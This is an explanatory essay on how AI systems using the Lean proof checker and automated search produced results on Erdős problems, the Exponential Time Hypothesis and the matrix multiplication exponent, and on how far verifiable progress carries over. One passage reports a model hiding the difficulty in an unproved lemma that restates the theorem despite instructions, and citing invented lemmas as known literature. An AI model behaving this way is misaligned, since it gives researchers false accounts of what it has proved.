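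Such powers help because they leave gaps in the sums. For example, with $3^5 = 243$ and $4^4 = 256$, the largest member of $A$ below 243 is $1+3+9+27+81 = 121$, and the largest member of $B$ below 256 is $1+4+16+64 = 85$. Their sum is 206, so no sum lies from 207 to 242. The proof uses such gaps repeatedly to thin out the sums.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement in a public collection at the time. It solved nine, or 2.5%. The nine come from seven numbered problems, two of which contributed two parts each, and two of the nine results settle variants of the listed problem. Two of the questions had been open for 56 years. The nine include problem 152, whose proof the agents in *OpenFrontiers* later looked up. The computation cost a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting the 344 searches that failed.

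For a second test, Gemini translated 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. To guard against bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gives the first few terms of its sequence. The agent proved 44 conjectures that people confirmed were correctly stated and previously unproved.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also applied the agent to an algorithm, anchored gradient descent-ascent, for problems in which one set of variables minimises a quantity while another maximises it. They left its step-size schedule blank so the agent could change the algorithm and its proof together. The agent found a new schedule and proved that the error after $t$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, which is faster than the earlier guarantee.

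### What the components contributed

After these runs, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested simpler versions of the agent on the nine solved Erdős problems. The basic agent also solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much as the full version on problems 125 and 138, but about half as much on the rest. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from the large language model in a simple loop with Lean.

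The comparison has a selection effect, because the nine problems are the ones that the full version had already solved. The basic agent might solve others that the full version missed, or it might solve fewer in total. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit the basic agent's success to Lean's error messages and better language models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messages, because every version they compared on this point received them.

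The final check matters because a reader of an ordinary written proof could easily have missed either of two faults in the model's unsuccessful attempts. In many of them, the model moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, even when told not to. In others, it relied on invented lemmas that it described as known results from the literature.

People supplied the questions and decided whether the formal versions matched the intended meaning. According to Aarhus University, its mathematician Gergely Bérczi identified suitable problems, validated solutions and helped to write the proofs in ordinary language. In two of the Erdős problems, the agent's first proofs exposed an ambiguity in the word "density". Mathematicians corrected the statements, and the agent then solved the corrected versions.

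The work was divided differently for a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The agent solved a version about real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued functions, and the agent could not solve that version directly. A numerical search, separate from the agent's proof search, then suggested a counterexample. The researchers stated in Lean the conditions a counterexample had to satisfy, and the agent proved that this one met them.

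### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 used the proof checker differently. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition states values for three variables and is satisfied if at least one of those variables has its stated value. Trying all assignments takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs $2^{cn}$ steps.

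OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Their papers give algorithms whose running time is, apart from smaller factors,

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The fraction multiplying $n$ tends to zero, so the running time eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every fixed $c > 0$. The result is very unlikely to have been published before without anyone noticing. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume this hypothesis or a stronger one.

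张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, reports that OpenAI's model found the argument in natural language on October 16 and that the Lean version, which certified the result, followed a day later. Anthropic's model also found its algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The abstract of Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) likewise mentions the discovery before the formalisation, though this wording does not rule out that the model used Lean along the way.

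It is not unusual for AI to find a proof first and formalize it later. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, which reasons in natural language, solved an Erdős problem on irrational numbers, and another system, *LeanMarathon* (2026), later turned the argument into 8,513 lines of Lean. A list of machine-checked theorems by AI can include proofs found this way, so it is a poor measure of how well searches guided by a proof checker work.

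OpenAI's Lean proof also gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper, with $(\log\log n)^2$ in place of $\log\log n$. The table shows the fraction that multiplies $n$ under each bound, with logarithms to base 2 and the unknown constant set to 1. If the value is 1 or more, the bound is no improvement on trying every assignment.

| Number of variables | Bound in the papers | Bound in OpenAI's Lean proof |
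|---|---|---|
| $2^{16}$ | 1 | 4 |
| $2^{256}$ | 0.5 | 4 |
| $2^{65{,}536}$ | 0.06 | 1 |
| $2^{2^{32}}$ | 0.0005 | 0.016 |

Both columns tend to zero, so either bound refutes the hypothesis. The table also suggests why the algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, from the paper's own parameters, that the algorithm tries all assignments whenever there are fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input of that size. A search that scored programs by measured speed would have rated this algorithm no better than exhaustive search, so the score would have given no reason to keep it.

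Szeider also read OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. Anthropic relied more on AI at this stage. Its models wrote the Lean proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and models also compared it with the paper. Copies of one model may misread something in the same way, so Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short enough for a person to check. Both companies' Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers refer to a model of an ordinary computer. Novaknown reports that an independent researcher, Carlos Toledo, later connected the two with further checked proofs written by Claude agents, although some steps are still in prose.

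Human researchers did much of their work after the discovery. OpenAI's first version was reportedly unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are leading an effort to examine and explain the argument. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow recommends starting with a simpler proof that Ryan O'Donnell posted within days. Fortnow also explains the result's limits. For example, the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

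### The exponent of matrix multiplication

OpenAI completed the 9/4 result for matrix multiplication in November 2026. The result consists of an algorithm that achieves this exponent and a proof that no algorithm can achieve a lower one. According to Maier, OpenAI's AI had brought the exponent below 2.258 in late September, and OpenAI released an argument for 9/4 over the complex numbers on October 2.

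Rafael Pass soon found an independent constructive proof of this upper bound, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the bound to every number system in which division works. Shpilka (2026) wrote out the algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Amanov and colleagues also showed that this kind of argument cannot give a bound below 9/4, though a different method might.

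The November paper excludes that. For every $n \ge 2$, an arithmetic circuit that multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices needs at least

$$\frac{n^{9/4}}{2}$$

multiplications or divisions, even if additions cost nothing. For $n = 1{,}024$ this is about 3 million, while repeated use of AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method takes about 255 million. The previous lower bounds were constant multiples of $n^2$, which left open whether the exponent was 2, as many researchers expected.

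The proof is by contradiction. It uses networks of small arithmetic tables that test whether all the words in a list are different. If some algorithm beat 9/4, one could use it to compress these networks repeatedly, beyond the limit set by a separate theorem. Most of the paper's 111 pages explain how to turn a faster multiplication algorithm into a compression step.

A verifier can check a record-setting circuit by testing it or solving equations, but a proof of a lower bound must cover every possible circuit. Evolutionary search over algorithms can't establish a lower bound, because failing to find a better algorithm doesn't prove that none exists.

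The Lean theorem states that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field, and OpenAI packaged the statement for Lean's Comparator. The formal model omits division, which the paper allows. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields, so the difference matters little for the main result, but Lean did not check the exact bound above. The mismatch also suggests that the paper's argument and the formal version developed somewhat separately. Maier describes Lean as certifying a finished result. On December 5, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported an independent rebuild of the whole proof, which passed checks by two kernels.

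The October release, which included the first 9/4 argument, covered 372 major open problems. Such results are selective, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error, and none of the three had a formal proof. Certifying a proof at the end doesn't help find the theorem, but it can keep a mistake like that one out of the record.

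### When a simulator stands in for the workload

Most research has no exact verifier. Computer systems research, which designs schedulers, databases and networks, comes fairly close to having one. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Barbarians at the Gate* that the field suits AI-driven search because researchers can run a proposed algorithm on a real system or in a simulator and measure its performance. They used OpenEvolve to search for algorithms that handle cloud scheduling, process database queries and run large language models. Some of these algorithms beat the best human designs, running up to five times as fast or cutting costs by up to half.

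Calling such verifiers reliable is fair for only part of the scheduling task. A program can check exactly whether a scheduler assigned every job to a machine. But the score comes from a simulator, which is a simplified model of the machines, and the recorded jobs it replays are only a sample of the kind of jobs that will arrive later. The search never measures performance on future work in a real data centre, which is what people care about.

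Suppose a simulator of several data centres counts the price of computing but not the time it takes to move a job between them. A search that rewards low cost will favour schedulers that constantly move jobs to wherever the price is lowest. These schedulers are valid and score well, but they would be slow in practice. Running more simulations does not help, because every run leaves out the time spent moving jobs.

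The obvious remedy is to search with the simulator and then test the best few designs on real machines, much as RTLScout used a fast test first and an exhaustive one at the end. Testing on real machines is still not exact, because it covers only the conditions the researchers chose. Cheng and colleagues expect researchers to spend more time formulating problems and guiding the work as AI takes over algorithm design. In systems research, formulating the problem includes deciding what the simulator must contain.

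### When a benchmark stands in for progress

In machine-learning research, the usual stand-in is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Even if nobody cheats, selecting the highest score from many candidates exaggerates progress. For a model that answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, the standard error of its score on $m$ questions is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

When a model with a true accuracy of $p = 0.8$ is tested on $m = 1{,}000$ questions, the standard error of its score is about 1.3 percentage points. Suppose a search produces 500 variants of the model, all with this same true accuracy and with independent errors. The best variant will score about three standard errors above the truth on average, or almost 84%, which looks like a four-point gain although no variant has improved. Real variants share many of their errors, which reduces the effect. A fresh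 set of questions removes the selection bias, but only until the search starts selecting on that set too. Counting the gates of a circuit has no sampling error, so it does not create this bias.

A more basic difficulty is that the benchmark may not measure what researchers care about. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full version of AlphaProof Nexus for their large run partly because simpler agents had done poorly on competition problems. The basic agent then solved every open research problem in the comparison, usually at lower cost. They attribute this partly to improvements in language models since they made the choice, so the benchmark's ranking may have been right when they used it, though it was no longer a good guide by the time of the comparison.

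Benchmarks can also become too easy to distinguish between strong systems. *Eureka* (2026) reports that an open-weight model, with no special training for the task, proved 670 of 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems in Lean. Two systems that both score above 99% may differ greatly on harder mathematics, but this benchmark can no longer detect the difference. All 670 proofs are correct, so this is a limit of the problem set rather than a failure of the verifier.

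### How far results on checkable tasks carry over

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) compares tasks that have exact checking with tasks that lack it. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR now finds that it doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

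METR also finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is evidence that progress extends beyond tasks that can be checked automatically. But this finding is much less precise than a time horizon of 27 hours, because researchers can calculate a horizon only if they can tell which attempts succeeded. If success depends on whether a research direction was worth pursuing, people may not agree on the result for years.

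In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

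Their position and METR's findings are compatible, because performance can improve on both kinds of task while the gap between them grows. The gap could plausibly grow because an automatic verifier allows a search to discard millions of bad attempts and supplies a reward for training. Neither is possible when an expert needs a week to judge each attempt. Improvement on hard-to-score tasks suggests that some of the skill models gain on checkable tasks transfers to them, but how much remains uncertain.

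Cao and Yang go further and argue that both verifiers and representations limit open-ended discovery. Their verifier gap concerns research where nobody can yet write down what counts as success. A representation is the set of terms a search can use to express its candidates, and a search confined to it will miss anything that needs new terms. In a small example of this, every search method did better after Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one problem to admit a wider class of functions.

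Results on open problems partly support this argument. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that their successes are concentrated in fields where Lean's library is mature and tasks break down into manageable pieces. Their system could not solve most Erdős problems, and they consider problems that need extensive new theory even further out of reach. The 9/4 proof, however, introduces new kinds of tensor and a new way of measuring them, so an AI system can invent concepts when a proof needs them. But people had stated the question decades earlier, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. The proof is therefore evidence against a strict limit on representations and gives little evidence about research where nobody has yet formulated the question.

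### Making more of research checkable

Research that lacks exact checking can also gain it, as Fermat's Last Theorem recently did. Andrew Wiles's proof runs to 129 pages, and a community effort to write a proof in Lean began in 2024. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, completed a Lean proof in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

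Fortnow's post *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains why results in complexity theory are hard to formalise. A proof on paper may combine several fast computations and assume that the combination is fast too. A Lean proof has to show this for an actual machine model, which is tedious even when the only operations are comparing and combining bits. After Fortnow had drafted the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a major theorem of this kind, which says that random choices do not help programs with very little memory, and Fortnow added a note suggesting that readers might ignore the post.

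The same approach works for some software. *Eureka*, a free public service that tries to prove statements written in Lean, solved 850 of 866 program-verification tasks (98%). Google's verified quantum programs also show that a formal specification can make a search possible where testing could not. If proofs become easy enough to produce, researchers could require them for many programs that they now only test.

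This answers only part of Cao and Yang's objection, for two reasons. First, a specification makes a claim checkable by fixing its meaning in advance, which requires people to know what they want. Second, some claims depend on facts about the world that a proof can't establish. A scheduler's correctness can be formalised, but whether its workload resembles next year's can't be proved, and a drug's effect on patients has to be tested in a trial. The argument for making research checkable is strongest where the remaining obstacle is labour, as it was for Fermat's Last Theorem, and weakest where nobody can say what a proof should establish.

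In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, respondents said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. They conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the backlogs may have grown partly because scientists had better ideas, rather than because tests were slower.

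Something similar is happening in mathematics, even though proof checking is automatic there. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Lean can verify a proof of the 9/4 theorem in hours or days, but mathematicians who want to use its methods elsewhere still have to read 111 pages.
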